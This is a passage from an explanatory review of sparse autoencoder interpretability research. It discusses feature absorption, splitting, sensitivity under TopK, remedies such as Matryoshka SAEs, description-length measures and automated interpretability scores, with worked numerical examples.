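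The other predictor was whether a model groups things into broad categories as people do. People consider a buffalo and a spider more alike than either is to grass, and some models group them the same way. Colin and colleagues found correlations of 0.84 to 0.85 between this kind of agreement and the three scores when they used a large set of human similarity judgements. With a second set of judgements, the correlations were 0.60 to 0.71 and not statistically significant. Agreement on fine distinctions, such as how similar two species of butterfly are, did not predict the scores. This fits the research on chunks, since a feature that matches a familiar category may require less learning.

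These correlations all come from only six models, so a few changes in rank can alter them greatly. For example, swapping the top and bottom models in one of two identical rankings lowers the correlation between them from 1 to −0.43. Colin and colleagues also tested about 11 properties against three scores. If there were no real relationships, one or two of the 33 correlations would still be significant by chance. Seven were significant, but the three scores are so closely related that these aren't seven separate findings. Colin and colleagues add that locality and agreement with human categories may rise together, in which case only one of them might matter.

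Zimmermann and colleagues suspected that people would find a unit easier to interpret if its activation stood out sharply at one place in the image. They measured the contrast within each unit's activation map, but it correlated only weakly with people's accuracy, with correlations ranging from −0.24 to 0.14.

The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because Zimmermann and colleagues compared units within the same model, while Colin and colleagues compared averages for whole models. A neuron may also fire at a small spot for several unrelated reasons, so knowing where it fires wouldn't tell people what it means. SAE features might have this problem less often. But researchers haven't yet compared individual SAE features within the same model, so the most local features in a dictionary may not be the clearest to a reader.

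Designers may be able to make features more local. DINOv3's training encourages local features, and its click score was almost nine points higher than DINOv2's. But the two models differ in other ways, so this comparison can't show that locality caused the higher score.

### Why a small area is different from a small count

Colin and colleagues measure locality with what is also known as a sparsity measure, so their result is easy to misread. It measures how much of the image one feature covers, not how many features are active on one patch. A feature could cover a small area while dozens of others are active in the same place.

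When the number of active features per patch is fixed, making features more local can increase the number a reader has to examine. Most of the models in this study divided an image into 196 patches. With 38 active features on each patch, the image has 196 × 38 = 7,448 feature activations. If each active feature covers 50 patches on average, the image contains about 149 different features, compared with about 745 if each covers ten. The 745 features may be easier to understand individually, but a complete explanation of the image would be five times as long.

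Every SAE had an active count of 38, so the study can't show whether a count of 10 or 100 would have produced better scores. Researchers could test this by training several SAEs on the same model with the same dictionary size, varying only the active count, and repeating the click and description tasks.

Comparing values of k would require more than one SAE for each value, because even SAEs with the same number of active features can learn different features. Colin and colleagues trained a second SAE for each model, changing only the random starting point. They counted two features as a match if the angle between their directions was less than 60 degrees, which is a generous standard. Even so, only about half the features from CLIP and DINOv3 had a match in the second SAE, compared with 84% for DINOv2. Restricting the analysis to matched features had little effect on most models' click scores,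 but it lowered CLIP's by 3.3 points and raised SigLIP's by 2.9. A difference of that size between two values of k could therefore come from the random starting point.

Better scores on these tasks would still not reveal when a feature fails to activate where it should, as can happen with absorption. People learn about a feature from images that activate it strongly, then look for it in an image where it is important, so they never see the images it missed. A feature that responds to only some dogs could get an excellent score for the description "dog", and an overseer who relied on that description would wrongly assume that there was no dog whenever the feature was inactive.

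## How pressure for fewer active features changes what a feature means

Training an SAE to keep few features active can cause a feature to stay inactive in some cases where it should be active. The SAE can use fewer active features by having another feature also represent the first one's information in those cases, and it still reconstructs the model's activations just as well.

### How one feature absorbs another

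Suppose a text contains 100 different words that begin with S, and 20 of them, such as "short", also have features of their own. If the "starts with S" feature fires on every S word, 80 of the words need one active feature and 20 need two:

80 × 1 + 20 × 2 = 120 activations

The SAE can use fewer activations. If it adds the "starts with S" direction to the direction of the "short" feature, that feature reconstructs both facts about the word, and the "starts with S" feature can stay off. Doing the same for the other 19 words reduces the total to 100 activations, so the average per word falls from 1.2 to 1.0. The reconstruction is as good as before, but the "starts with S" feature now stays off for 20% of the words that start with S.

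The encoder can produce these gaps by subtracting the strength of "short" from the strength of "starts with S". For "snake", which has no feature of its own, the result is 1 − 0 = 1. For "short", it is 1 − 1 = 0, so the "starts with S" feature is off.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named this failure and reproduced it in artificial data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, an SAE recovered all four perfectly. The researchers then changed the data so that feature 1, present in 5% of inputs, appeared only when feature 0 was also present. Feature 0 was present in 25% of inputs. The SAE learned a version of feature 0 that fired only when feature 1 was absent, so it missed a fifth of feature 0's occurrences, as in the example above. It still recovered the two independent features perfectly.

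Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, prove a more general result about two concepts, one of which never occurs without the other. Let the general concept have strength a, and let the specific one have strength b in a direction at right angles to it. If the specific feature takes over a share t of the general feature's work, the L1 penalty for the pair is

(1 − t)a + √(t²a² + b²)

When a and b are both 1, the penalty is 2 with no absorption, 1.62 when t is one half and 1.41 when absorption is complete. Because the penalty falls steadily as absorption increases, gradient-based training is pushed toward absorption throughout. Under the TopK rule, by contrast, the number of active features drops from two to one only when absorption is complete, but the SAE can then use the free place for another feature and reduce its reconstruction error. Both results hold however strong the two concepts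 are.

### Absorption in a language model

Chanin and colleagues looked for the same thing in SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model. They had the model name the first letter of words, a task with clear answers. For comparison, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that finds the direction in the activations that best separates two groups, such as words beginning with S and all other words.

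In one SAE with an active count of 59, a feature seemed to mean "starts with S". It fired on the other S words in a test prompt but not on "short", although the probe classified "short" as an S word and the model could spell it. A feature for "short" and "SHORT" fired instead. Its direction matched the probe's only about a fifth as well as the first feature's did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activations.

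To check whether the model was using this information, Chanin and colleagues switched off the "short" feature. This affected the model's preference for the correct letter far more than switching off any other feature. After they removed the part of the feature that pointed in the probe's direction, switching the feature off no longer had a significant effect. The "short" feature therefore carried information the model used about how the word began, although its label doesn't indicate this.

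Someone reading an attribution graph for this prompt would see "short" where they expected "starts with S". Absorption also makes a circuit that covers many prompts larger. In the example with 100 words, a full account of how the model recognises an initial S needs one feature without absorption and 21 with it.

Chanin and colleagues calculated an absorption rate by dividing the number of absorbed words by the number the probe classified correctly. The rate rose as the number of active features fell, and was higher in larger dictionaries. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. These rates are probably too low, because a word counted as absorbed only if the main feature was completely inactive and one other feature had by far the largest effect.

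First-letter features in SAEs with low active counts usually fired on words with the right letter but missed many others. They caught more of these words at high active counts, but also fired on words with other first letters. Judging features only by the examples that activate them favours SAEs with low active counts, because those examples don't include the words the features miss. The best balance came at about 25 to 50 active features in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second, though this varied by letter.

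### Splitting and composite features

If all 100 S words had their own features, each could absorb the general direction, and "starts with S" would never fire. This would be an extreme case of feature splitting, in which several narrow features replace a broad one. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a "punctuation marks" feature that splits into features for commas, full stops and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general.

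Splitting is often less of a problem for a reader than absorption. In one SAE, Chanin and colleagues found one feature for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". Both have simple labels, together they cover the letter, and a person may prefer to have them separate. Absorption can instead produce a feature for "starts with S, except for these 20 words", and a reader has no way to guess the exceptions. Splitting was also more common when fewer features were active.

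A composite feature combines concepts that a reader might want to keep separate. Chanin and colleagues describe earlier work that trained a second SAE on the feature directions of a first and split an "Einstein" feature into parts that included "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Like the "French question" feature in the earlier example, the "Einstein" feature reduces the number of active features but makes a general concept harder to follow, because it contains part of the model's representation of physicists.

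Pressure for sparsity can also erase specific concepts. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider related concepts that are active together, such as apple, banana and pear. They also use the word "absorption", but for a case in which one "fruit" feature replaces the specific ones. Suppose that k such concepts are active, that each has a part of size a that the others lack, and that each active feature costs λ. Separate features cost λk in total. A single "fruit" feature costs only λ, but it leaves a reconstruction error of a²k. It is therefore the cheaper choice when

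λ > a²k/(k − 1)

If a is 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for two fruits and about 0.33 for four, so it takes less pressure to erase the differences when more fruits occur together. The evidence from a real language model is mixed. Zhang and colleagues preregistered a test that required a correlation of −0.6 or lower, but the result was +0.41. They then developed a different measure, and its results matched the theory, including on groups of words they had set aside.

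### When the active count is too low or too high

Absorption requires one concept to always accompany another, but the mixing that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe in *Sparse but Wrong* requires only that the concepts be correlated, meaning they occur together more or less often than by chance.

Suppose that out of 100 inputs, ten contain only concept A, ten contain only concept B, ten contain both and the rest contain neither. Each concept has strength 1, and their directions are at right angles. If an SAE can use only one feature per input, and its two features point exactly along A and B, it leaves out one concept on each of the ten inputs that contain both, for a total squared error of 10. If the B feature is tilted about 32 degrees towards A, the SAE reconstructs B alone slightly less well but A and B together much better, and the total error falls to about 3.8. Training to reduce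 this error will therefore favor the tilted feature, although it no longer stands for B alone.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found this in artificial data with five concepts, of which two were active on average. The fifth concept tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an active count of 2 learned all five correctly. They started another SAE from the correct answer but limited its active count to 1.8. Training moved it away from that answer, and the features for the other four concepts each picked up some of the fifth. When they reversed the correlation, those features picked up a negative amount of the fifth concept instead. They suggest that a feature for French poetry might contain a meaningless negative amount of "Harry Potter" because the two rarely occur together.

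They also trained SAEs on 50 artificial concepts, with 11 active on average. With 11 active features, the SAE learned every concept correctly. With 5, every feature mixed concepts together, yet the SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary under the same limit. Researchers often compare SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations at a given active count, and that comparison would have led them to reject the correct dictionary.

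Allowing 18 active features also produced some mixed features, although many others were still correct. A likely reason is that an SAE allowed more active features than it needs can reconstruct the same activations in many ways, so training is less likely to find the meaningful directions.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 32,768 features on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, varying how many features were active per token. They then used small sets of features as classifiers on more than 100 tasks. Performance peaked at around 200 active features per token for both models, whereas many public SAEs have fewer than 100.

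Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so the researchers needed another way to choose how many features should be active. They reasoned that most features in a dictionary are irrelevant to any given token, so a clean feature's direction should usually barely overlap with the token's activations. A feature that mixes many concepts will overlap with the activations of many more tokens. They calculated the overlap between every feature and a batch of activations, sorted the values and looked at one about halfway down the list. A lower value at that point suggests cleaner features.

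In the data with 50 concepts, this value was lowest at the correct count, 11. The results for language models were less clear. For one set of Gemma SAEs, the value stayed nearly flat over a wide range of counts, with no clear minimum, though it rose sharply when the count was too low. The best classification results came just before that rise. The method also takes a lot of compute, because it requires training a series of SAEs. In one layer of Gemma, a count of 750 seemed to make some features cleaner and others more mixed, so there may be no single count that suits every feature.

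A count of 200 active features shouldn't become a rule, since 25 to 100 worked best on the spelling task with other SAEs for the same model. But if 200 is roughly right, features are cleanest when far too many are active for anyone to read them all, so a designer would have to decide separately how many to show.

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found that an SAE also mixes correlated concepts when it has fewer features than the model has concepts, and that this is worse in smaller dictionaries. Absorption is worse in larger dictionaries, so changing the size alone can't solve both problems.

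### Features that do not fire on matching text

A feature's sensitivity is how reliably it fires on new text that fits its description, and absorption is one cause of low sensitivity. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) developed a general test of sensitivity. They collected 15 short excerpts that activated a feature and asked a language model to write ten new texts of the same kind. If the excerpts were all about watermelons, for example, the new texts would be too. They measured sensitivity as the share of new texts on which the feature fired. The language model never saw a written description of the feature, so an inaccurate description couldn't lower the score.

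The researchers sampled 10,000 features from a dictionary of about a million for Gemma-2-2B, and 2,061 of them were suitable for testing. Most of these were fairly sensitive. Each also had an automated interpretability score, which measures how well a language model can use a written description of a feature to tell where it fires. Some features that seemed well described were still unreliable on new text. Of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 out of 1, 82 (about 6%) fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 of those fired on a fifth or fewer.

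These misses could have occurred simply because the new texts were poor matches, so human annotators compared some of them with the original excerpts without knowing where each text came from. They judged 79% of the 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the 24 texts that did activate it. The sample was small, but only one of the 62 failed texts seemed unrelated.

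Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries of about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. In dictionaries of the same size, it was slightly higher when more features were active. These averages may overstate sensitivity because the researchers left out features that were too rare to test or that stopped firing when they shortened the excerpts. This removed 79% of the features in the largest dictionaries. An overseer looking for a rare kind of misbehaviour might need the features that were left out.

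### How a fixed number of places causes misses

Under the TopK rule, whether a feature fires depends on the other features as well as on the text. Suppose k is 3 and the four highest strengths are 5, 3, 1.02 and 1.00. The third feature fires. If someone rewords the sentence and the strengths become 4.9, 3.1, 0.99 and 1.01, the third feature drops to zero, even though its strength has barely changed. The zero means only that three other features were stronger, so the concept may still be present.

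*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with three dictionary sizes and three values of k, then checked whether features that fired on a text also fired on a paraphrase of it. The effect was clearest for features they called rare, which were active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs.

| Places for active features (k) | Share of rare-feature activations that survived a paraphrase |
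|---|---|
| 32 | 64.5% |
| 64 | 59.1% |
| 128 | 49.7% |

Dictionary size made little difference, with averages between 57% and 59%. Rare features became less reliable as k grew, but reconstruction improved, so measuring reconstruction would not reveal the problem. In the SAEs with the largest dictionary and the highest k, about 94% of the activations closest to the cutoff disappeared after a paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those furthest from it. One feature ranked 128th, the last active place, only 0.022 above the cutoff, and fell to 155th after a paraphrase.

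Huang and colleagues found that more active features made rare ones less reliable, while Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity rose with the active count. The difference may come from which activations they tested. Tian and colleagues mostly built their new texts from a feature's strongest examples. Huang and colleagues included every text on which a feature fired, however weakly, and raising k adds many weak activations just above the cutoff. A higher active count might make a feature's strong activations more reliable while also adding weak ones that are easily lost. Huang and colleagues also averaged the activations of all the tokens in a text before applying SAEs they had trained on single tokens, so their percentages may not apply to ordinary use.

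They tried to repair the problem by training on pairs of texts and paraphrases. An extra penalty pushed the features that were active on the original text to stay above the competing features on the paraphrase. With GPT-2, this raised the share of rare-feature activations that survived from 46.7% to 55.5% on new texts, with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. The same training helped slightly with the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B but not with Gemma-2-9B. Forcing a wider gap at the cutoff for all inputs quadrupled the reconstruction error and left rare features less reliable than before.

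### Nested dictionaries and consistency penalties

The best-known remedy for absorption is the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes training several dictionaries at once, each contained in the next. A dictionary of 65,536 features might contain smaller ones with its first 2,048, 8,192, 16,384 and 32,768 features. Each dictionary has to reconstruct the activations using only its own features.

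This penalizes gaps in general features. Suppose "starts with S" is in the smallest dictionary and "short" is only in the largest. If the general feature stays off on the word "short", the smallest dictionary has no other feature to reconstruct the initial S, so its error rises even if the "short" feature supplies the S in the largest dictionary. However, the small inner dictionaries may be prone to the mixing that Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso found in narrow SAEs, and those researchers propose a modified Matryoshka design.

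Jin and colleagues instead add a penalty that depends on how features behave across a whole batch of inputs. For each feature, they find the one with the most similar direction and calculate

penalty = c² × (‖u‖ + ‖v‖)

Here c is the cosine similarity of the two directions, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The penalty treats negative values of c as 0. The lists u and v contain the two features' strengths on every input in the batch, and ‖u‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared strengths in u.

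In the example with 100 S words, suppose one specific feature covers all 20 special words. Without absorption, its direction is at right angles to that of "starts with S", so c and the penalty are both 0. With full absorption, the directions are 45 degrees apart and c² is 0.5. The general feature has strength 1 on 80 words and the specific one has strength √2 on 20, so the penalty is 0.5 × (√80 + √40), or about 7.6. The sum in brackets is also lower without absorption, at 14.5 compared with 15.3, whereas the ordinary L1 penalty is lower with absorption. Jin and colleagues prove that once absorption passes a certain level, any further absorption increases this sum. In their SAEs, 88.1% of the 4,555 absorbed pairs they checked were past that level, and the rest involved little absorption.

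The comparison covers four sparse autoencoder (SAE) designs on Gemma-2-2B, each with 65,536 features and an average of 100 active. The third, OrtSAE, penalises features for pointing in similar directions. Output fidelity is 1 if the model's output stays the same when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the model's activations. The figures are averages over five training runs.

| Design | Absorption rate | Average similarity to nearest feature | Output fidelity | Automated interpretability score |
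|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 19.1% | 0.333 | 0.9621 | 0.931 |
| Matryoshka | 3.6% | 0.187 | 0.9597 | 0.931 |
| OrtSAE | 8.2% | 0.104 | 0.9615 | 0.930 |
| BatchTopK with consistency penalty | 6.6% | 0.099 | 0.9628 | 0.931 |

Jin and colleagues write that their consistency penalty gives the lowest absorption in this comparison, but by their own figures, Matryoshka SAEs have less. Matryoshka SAEs also had less absorption on Llama-3-8B, at 3.5% compared with 4.1%. The consistency penalty does better at keeping features distinct and preserving the model's output. Its absorption rate may differ from OrtSAE's only by chance, since the margins of error overlap.

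Nesting had little effect on output fidelity in these results. The Matryoshka SAE distorted the model's output about 6% more than BatchTopK did, but in a later layer of the same model it preserved the output slightly better. The consistency penalty barely reduces fidelity at the strength that Jin and colleagues chose. Doubling that strength reduced absorption from 5.9% to 4.3% in a separate test, but lowered output fidelity from 0.963 to 0.952. They also warn that the penalty may suppress distinct features that happen to point in similar directions.

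Another approach changes the training text. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) reports less absorption in both Gemma-2-2B and the smaller Pythia-160M after disrupting which words occur together.

Reducing absorption doesn't guarantee that features will fire reliably. Tian and colleagues found that the sensitivity of Matryoshka SAEs still fell as their dictionaries grew. Automated interpretability scores also don't reflect lower absorption. In Jin and colleagues' comparison, the scores were almost identical for all four designs, so a designer who relied on them would have no reason to choose the SAE with a fifth as much absorption.

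## Counting bits instead of active features

An SAE can lower its active count by adding narrow features to its dictionary, because the count includes no penalty for a larger dictionary. Ayonrinde and colleagues propose a measure that accounts for dictionary size. They argue that an explanation should have a short description length, which is the number of bits needed to write it down in full. This length depends on the active count and on the bits needed to specify which features are active and how strong each one is.

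### The cost of naming a feature

Ayonrinde and colleagues imagine using an SAE to send a model's activations to a friend. For each token, the sender transmits the active features and their strengths, and the friend uses the decoder to rebuild the activations. The friend needs the decoder only once, so with enough data it adds a negligible number of bits per token. The researcher sets a limit on error and picks the SAE with the shortest description among those that meet it.

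Picking one feature out of a dictionary of D takes log₂ D bits, because each bit halves the number of candidates. If each strength takes B bits, then

description length ≈ active count × (log₂ D + B)

Suppose two SAEs reconstruct the activations equally well, and each strength takes 4 bits. One SAE has 20 active features from a dictionary of 16,384 (2¹⁴), so it needs 20 × (14 + 4) = 360 bits per token. The other has 16 active features from a dictionary of 1,048,576 (2²⁰), so it needs 16 × (20 + 4) = 384 bits. The sparser SAE has the longer description because identifying each active feature in its larger dictionary takes six more bits. With 15 active features, its description would be as long as the other SAE's.

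This ranking depends on how precisely the sender reports the strengths:

| Bits per strength | 20 active from 16,384 | 16 active from 1,048,576 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (on or off only) | 280 | 320 |
| 4 | 360 | 384 |
| 10 | 480 | 480 |
| 16 | 600 | 576 |

When each strength takes more than 10 bits, the sparser SAE again needs fewer bits in total, because it has fewer strengths to send. So a researcher who compares SAEs this way has to justify the precision as well as the error limit. Ayonrinde and colleagues round the strengths as coarsely as they can without noticeably increasing the error.

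For the GPT-2 SAE with 65 active features out of 25,000, the paper uses 7 bits for each active feature's strength and gets 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 of the model's activations at the same precision would take 5,376 bits. A dictionary could instead have a separate entry for every possible 128-token text, so that only one feature is ever active. Identifying that feature would take 1,999 bits and its strength another 7, for a total of about 2,006. The paper gives 13,993, apparently because it multiplies 1,999 by 7 instead of adding. The ordinary SAE has the shortest description with either figure, but the comparison favors it because it loses some information and the other two methods lose none.

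### When some features fire more often than others

The formula gives an upper limit. It assumes that every feature is equally likely to be active, and it spends bits on the order of the names, which doesn't matter. A better code gives common features shorter names. If a feature fires on a share p of tokens, reporting whether it is on takes an average of

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per token. This is 1 bit for a feature that fires half the time and about 0.01 bits for one that fires once in 1,000 tokens. Adding up H(p) for every feature gives the cost of all the names.

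If all features fire equally often, the names then take 222 bits instead of 280 in the first SAE, and 279 instead of 320 in the second. Including 4-bit strengths, the totals are 302 and 343, so the first SAE still needs fewer bits. Unequal firing rates can reduce the number of bits much further. If ten features in the first SAE were always on and the rest shared the other ten places equally, the names would take 121 bits, because always-on features don't need to be reported.

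Counting bits can also change which SAE ranks better. In the earlier example, 40 of 100 tokens are in French, 40 are in questions and 20 are in both. The SAE with three features had the lower active count, but each of its features fires on 20% of tokens, so it requires 3 × H(0.2) = 2.17 bits per token. The SAE with only "French" and "question" requires 2 × H(0.4) = 1.94. If 35 of the 40 French tokens were also in questions, the three features would require only 1.51 bits, and the "French question" feature would be worth adding. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest using this comparison to decide when feature splitting is useful.

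Description length doesn't automatically discourage absorption, though. Suppose half of all tokens are about animals, and half of those are about birds. An SAE with absorption has a "bird" feature and an "other animal" feature, which together take 2 × H(0.25) = 1.62 bits to report. If "animal" fires for birds too, and the sender reports each feature separately, the total rises to H(0.5) + H(0.25) = 1.81 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues reduce it to 1.5 by reporting "bird" only when "animal" is on. So the complete "animal" feature gives a shorter description only if the code uses the fact that every bird is an animal.

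### Why the features must make sense separately

A compressed computer file is short, but nobody can read it. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a second requirement, independent additivity. If e(z) is the explanation of a set of active features, then

e(z₁ + z₂ + …) ≈ e(z₁) + e(z₂) + …

For example, when "French" and "question" are both active, the explanation should be "a French question", with no extra meaning that appears only when they occur together. The argument for this requirement is that people can't keep track of arbitrary interactions. A dictionary of 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs, and far more groups of three or more. With independent additivity, a person can also predict what strengthening one feature will do without checking the others.

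An ordinary SAE meets this requirement when it reconstructs activations, because its decoder adds the features' directions. But even if the three features in the medical example add up to a perfect reconstruction, they could still interact in how they affect whether the model refuses.

Some concepts may also need more than one direction. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) grouped a vision model's directions into blocks that switch on together, which gave shorter descriptions than separate directions. The concepts they found typically had two to four dimensions. Blocks save bits because one name covers several directions. If 20 active directions formed five blocks of four, chosen from 4,096 blocks, the names would take 5 × 12 bits and the strengths 20 × 4 bits, for a total of 140 bits, compared with 360 for separate features.

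The directions inside a block don't have meanings of their own, because rotated axes would describe the same points equally well. In a block for rabbit faces, for example, different regions correspond to the nose and the eyes. A person could read the blocks one at a time but might have to consider up to four numbers together in each. That is about as many variables as people could relate in experiments by Halford and colleagues, so the shorter description may be harder to use.

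Choosing the shortest description can also favour features that mix concepts. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that if the most accurate SAE with a given number of active features mixes concepts, any SAE with one concept per feature needs more active features to be as accurate. For a fixed dictionary size and precision, description length is proportional to the number of active features, so the SAE with one concept per feature also needs a longer description.

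### An experiment with handwritten digits

Ayonrinde and colleagues tried their method on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They trained SAEs with different dictionary sizes and numbers of active features, kept settings that gave the same reconstruction error, and rounded the feature strengths to about 5 bits each.

SAEs with small dictionaries and many active features had long descriptions because each description had to list many activation strengths. Their features were small fragments of digits or vague patterns covering much of the image. SAEs with large dictionaries and few active features also had long descriptions, because identifying each active feature takes more bits when the dictionary is larger. Their features looked like whole digits from the training images. The SAE with the shortest description was between these extremes, and its features looked like pen strokes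 that several digits could share.

Strokes are a sensible way to describe how digits are built, and choosing the lowest active count would not have selected them. But the researchers judged the features by looking at them and didn't test whether other people understood them better. Someone who only wants to know which digit an image shows might prefer a feature for a whole "7". Handwritten digits also have obvious parts, which a language model's activations may not have.

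### Features that are only on or off

Leaving out the strengths is an easy way to save bits. In the example with 20 active features from 16,384, it shortens the description from 360 bits to 280. It might also make features clearer, because many have an obvious meaning only when they fire strongly. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) describes a feature that fired strongly in the documentation inside Python code but weakly in all sorts of unrelated text.

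Quirke and colleagues modified the TopK rule so that every strength it keeps becomes 1, which makes each feature either on or off. Most of their tests used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a network component's output from its input. They calculated automated interpretability scores for 400 features per transcoder. In a small model with 135 million parameters, on/off features generally scored higher than ordinary ones when every feature counted equally. When the researchers gave more weight to features that fired more often, the on/off features often scored slightly lower.

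The weighting mattered because some on/off features fired very often and had no clear meaning. One fired on more than half of all tokens, whereas no ordinary feature in the same layer fired on more than 10%. Quirke and colleagues suspect that information once carried by weak activations had moved into these frequent features. The weighted score is probably more relevant to an overseer, since frequent features will turn up in almost every explanation.

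In a larger model, on/off features did better with or without the weighting, but that result comes from a single training run. On/off features reconstructed activations less accurately than ordinary features when the same number were active. An SAE might need more active on/off features to match the accuracy of ordinary ones, and in the 360-bit example the bits saved would be enough to describe only five more. Quirke and colleagues do not recommend on/off features for most purposes.

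Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, came closer to using bits as a training target. Their features were also on or off, and training penalized an estimate of the features' total entropy, which H(p) gives for a single feature. They compared their method with TopK SAEs in five layers from two language models. It found more features with an automated interpretability score above zero in four of the layers, but its average score was lower in all five. In one layer, for example, it found 3,882 such features to TopK's 2,540, but its average score was 0.36 to TopK's 0.44. Cho and colleagues think their method finds complex features that are hard to put into words, which would mean that a code can be efficient for a computer but still hard for a person to read.

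Frequent features are also a problem for description length, because identifying them takes few bits. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined hundreds of SAEs and found that the features responsible for the largest shares of total activation were less interpretable than the rest. SAEs with lower active counts also tended to concentrate activation in fewer features. A bit count could therefore favour an SAE that relies heavily on a few features that are hard to interpret.

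### Do people find shorter descriptions easier?

Ayonrinde and colleagues offer description length partly as a cheaper substitute for human ratings, but no published experiment seems to have tested whether people better understand SAEs with shorter descriptions. Researchers could test this by asking people to predict the model's behaviour from each of two SAEs that the measures rank differently, such as the 360-bit and 384-bit ones. For now, the closest evidence comes from research on memory.

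The experiments that Miller reviewed suggest that memory for lists is limited by the number of chunks, not the number of bits. In one of them, by Pollack, the total information people retained rose almost in proportion to the information in each item. If a reader already knows what the labels in an explanation mean, the number of labels is probably a better guide to the load on memory than the number of bits.

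Description length predicts what people find difficult much better when the code resembles the way people think. In *A theory of memory for binary sequences* (2021), Planton, van Kerkoerle and colleagues had people listen to repeating sequences of two tones, A and B, and detect occasional wrong notes. At one bit per tone, every 16-tone sequence takes 16 bits, so a plain bit count can't explain why some are harder. The researchers instead wrote each sequence as a program with instructions to stay on the same tone, switch or repeat a pattern. Alternating between the tones needs a very short program, while an irregular sequence needs a long one.

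For ten sequences of 16 tones, program length correlated at 0.94 with people's average ratings of complexity and at 0.98 with how poorly they detected wrong notes. With 12 tones, the correlations were about 0.6, and with six tones, program length had no significant effect. Planton and colleagues had predicted that the relationship would weaken for shorter sequences, because people can remember them without compressing them. Similarly, readers may gain little from a more compact code when an explanation has only a few parts.

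The right code may also depend on the reader. *The language of geometry* reports that program length predicted how many errors educated adults made remembering sequences of locations. For children and for the Munduruku, an indigenous people of the Amazon, the researchers had to use a language with fewer instructions. The paper also cites work by Feldman in which the length of a logical rule predicted how hard it was to learn. Learning a rule is closer to what an overseer has to do than remembering locations is.

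In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) define description length relative to a background theory, which could in principle include what the reader knows. They add that interpretability researchers have not yet agreed on the right measure of simplicity. In the SAE formula, the only shared knowledge is the decoder. A feature that fires on the 0.13% of tokens in Arabic script takes about 9.6 bits to name each time, though a reader who recognises Arabic can understand it immediately. A feature that fires on a quarter of all tokens needs only 2 bits, even if it takes a paragraph to explain.

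Researchers also can't correct for this just by giving familiar items shorter codes. In *Chunking and Redintegration in Verbal Short-Term Memory*, Norris, Kalm and Hall (2019) found that people seemed to compress familiar three-word groups into single units. Familiar pairs seemed to help in a different way, by letting people reconstruct a fading memory from what they already knew.

An overseer also has to learn the dictionary. A computer can use the same decoder for billions of tokens, so describing the decoder adds very few bits per token. But an overseer who reads a few hundred prompts may meet many features only once and still have to learn what each one means. A dictionary of a million narrow features could therefore be much harder for the overseer to use than the six extra bits per name suggest.

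## Automated scores as a stand-in for human readers

Testing people on every feature in a large dictionary would take too long, so researchers usually use language models instead. One model describes a feature from examples, and another uses the description to predict where the feature fires. The feature's score reflects how accurate those predictions are. These scores are the main evidence on how the number of active features affects interpretability. They tend to fall as that number rises, which supports the case for sparsity, but a feature can score well without helping an overseer understand much about the model.

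### How a language model scores a feature

The method dates from 2023, when researchers had GPT-4 describe neurons in GPT-2. Others soon applied it to SAE features. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) used it on millions of SAE features and added cheaper ways to score the descriptions. They ran 10 million tokens of text through a model and recorded where each feature fired. They then showed another language model 40 short snippets that activated each feature, with the activating tokens highlighted, and asked for a description. They estimated the cost at about $200 for a million features.

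The choice of snippets affects the description. If they all come from a feature's strongest activations, the description tends to be precise but may not fit the weaker ones. If they are spread evenly across the whole range of strengths, the description can become too broad to be useful.

Jin and colleagues give a real example. The snippets include a "round bowl", a "circular" cross section and the "circular" features of the Moon, and the description is "words describing round or circular shapes". The predicting model then gets 15 new snippets without highlighting and lists the ones it predicts will activate the feature. Five of the new snippets clearly mention something round, such as a hole or a flying disc. Another mentions the "eleventh round" of a sports series. A model following the description would probably leave that one out, which would be a mistake if the feature responds to the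 word "round" in every sense.

Researchers use three main scores. For a simulation score, the model predicts the feature's strength on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted strengths p and the actual strengths a:

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²)

Here ā and p̄ are the averages. Suppose that in the phrase "a round table with cylindrical legs", the feature has strength 10 on "round", 3 on "cylindrical" and 0 on the other four words. A model that predicts 10 for both shape words and 0 for the rest picks the right words but overestimates the strength on "cylindrical", so it scores 0.83.

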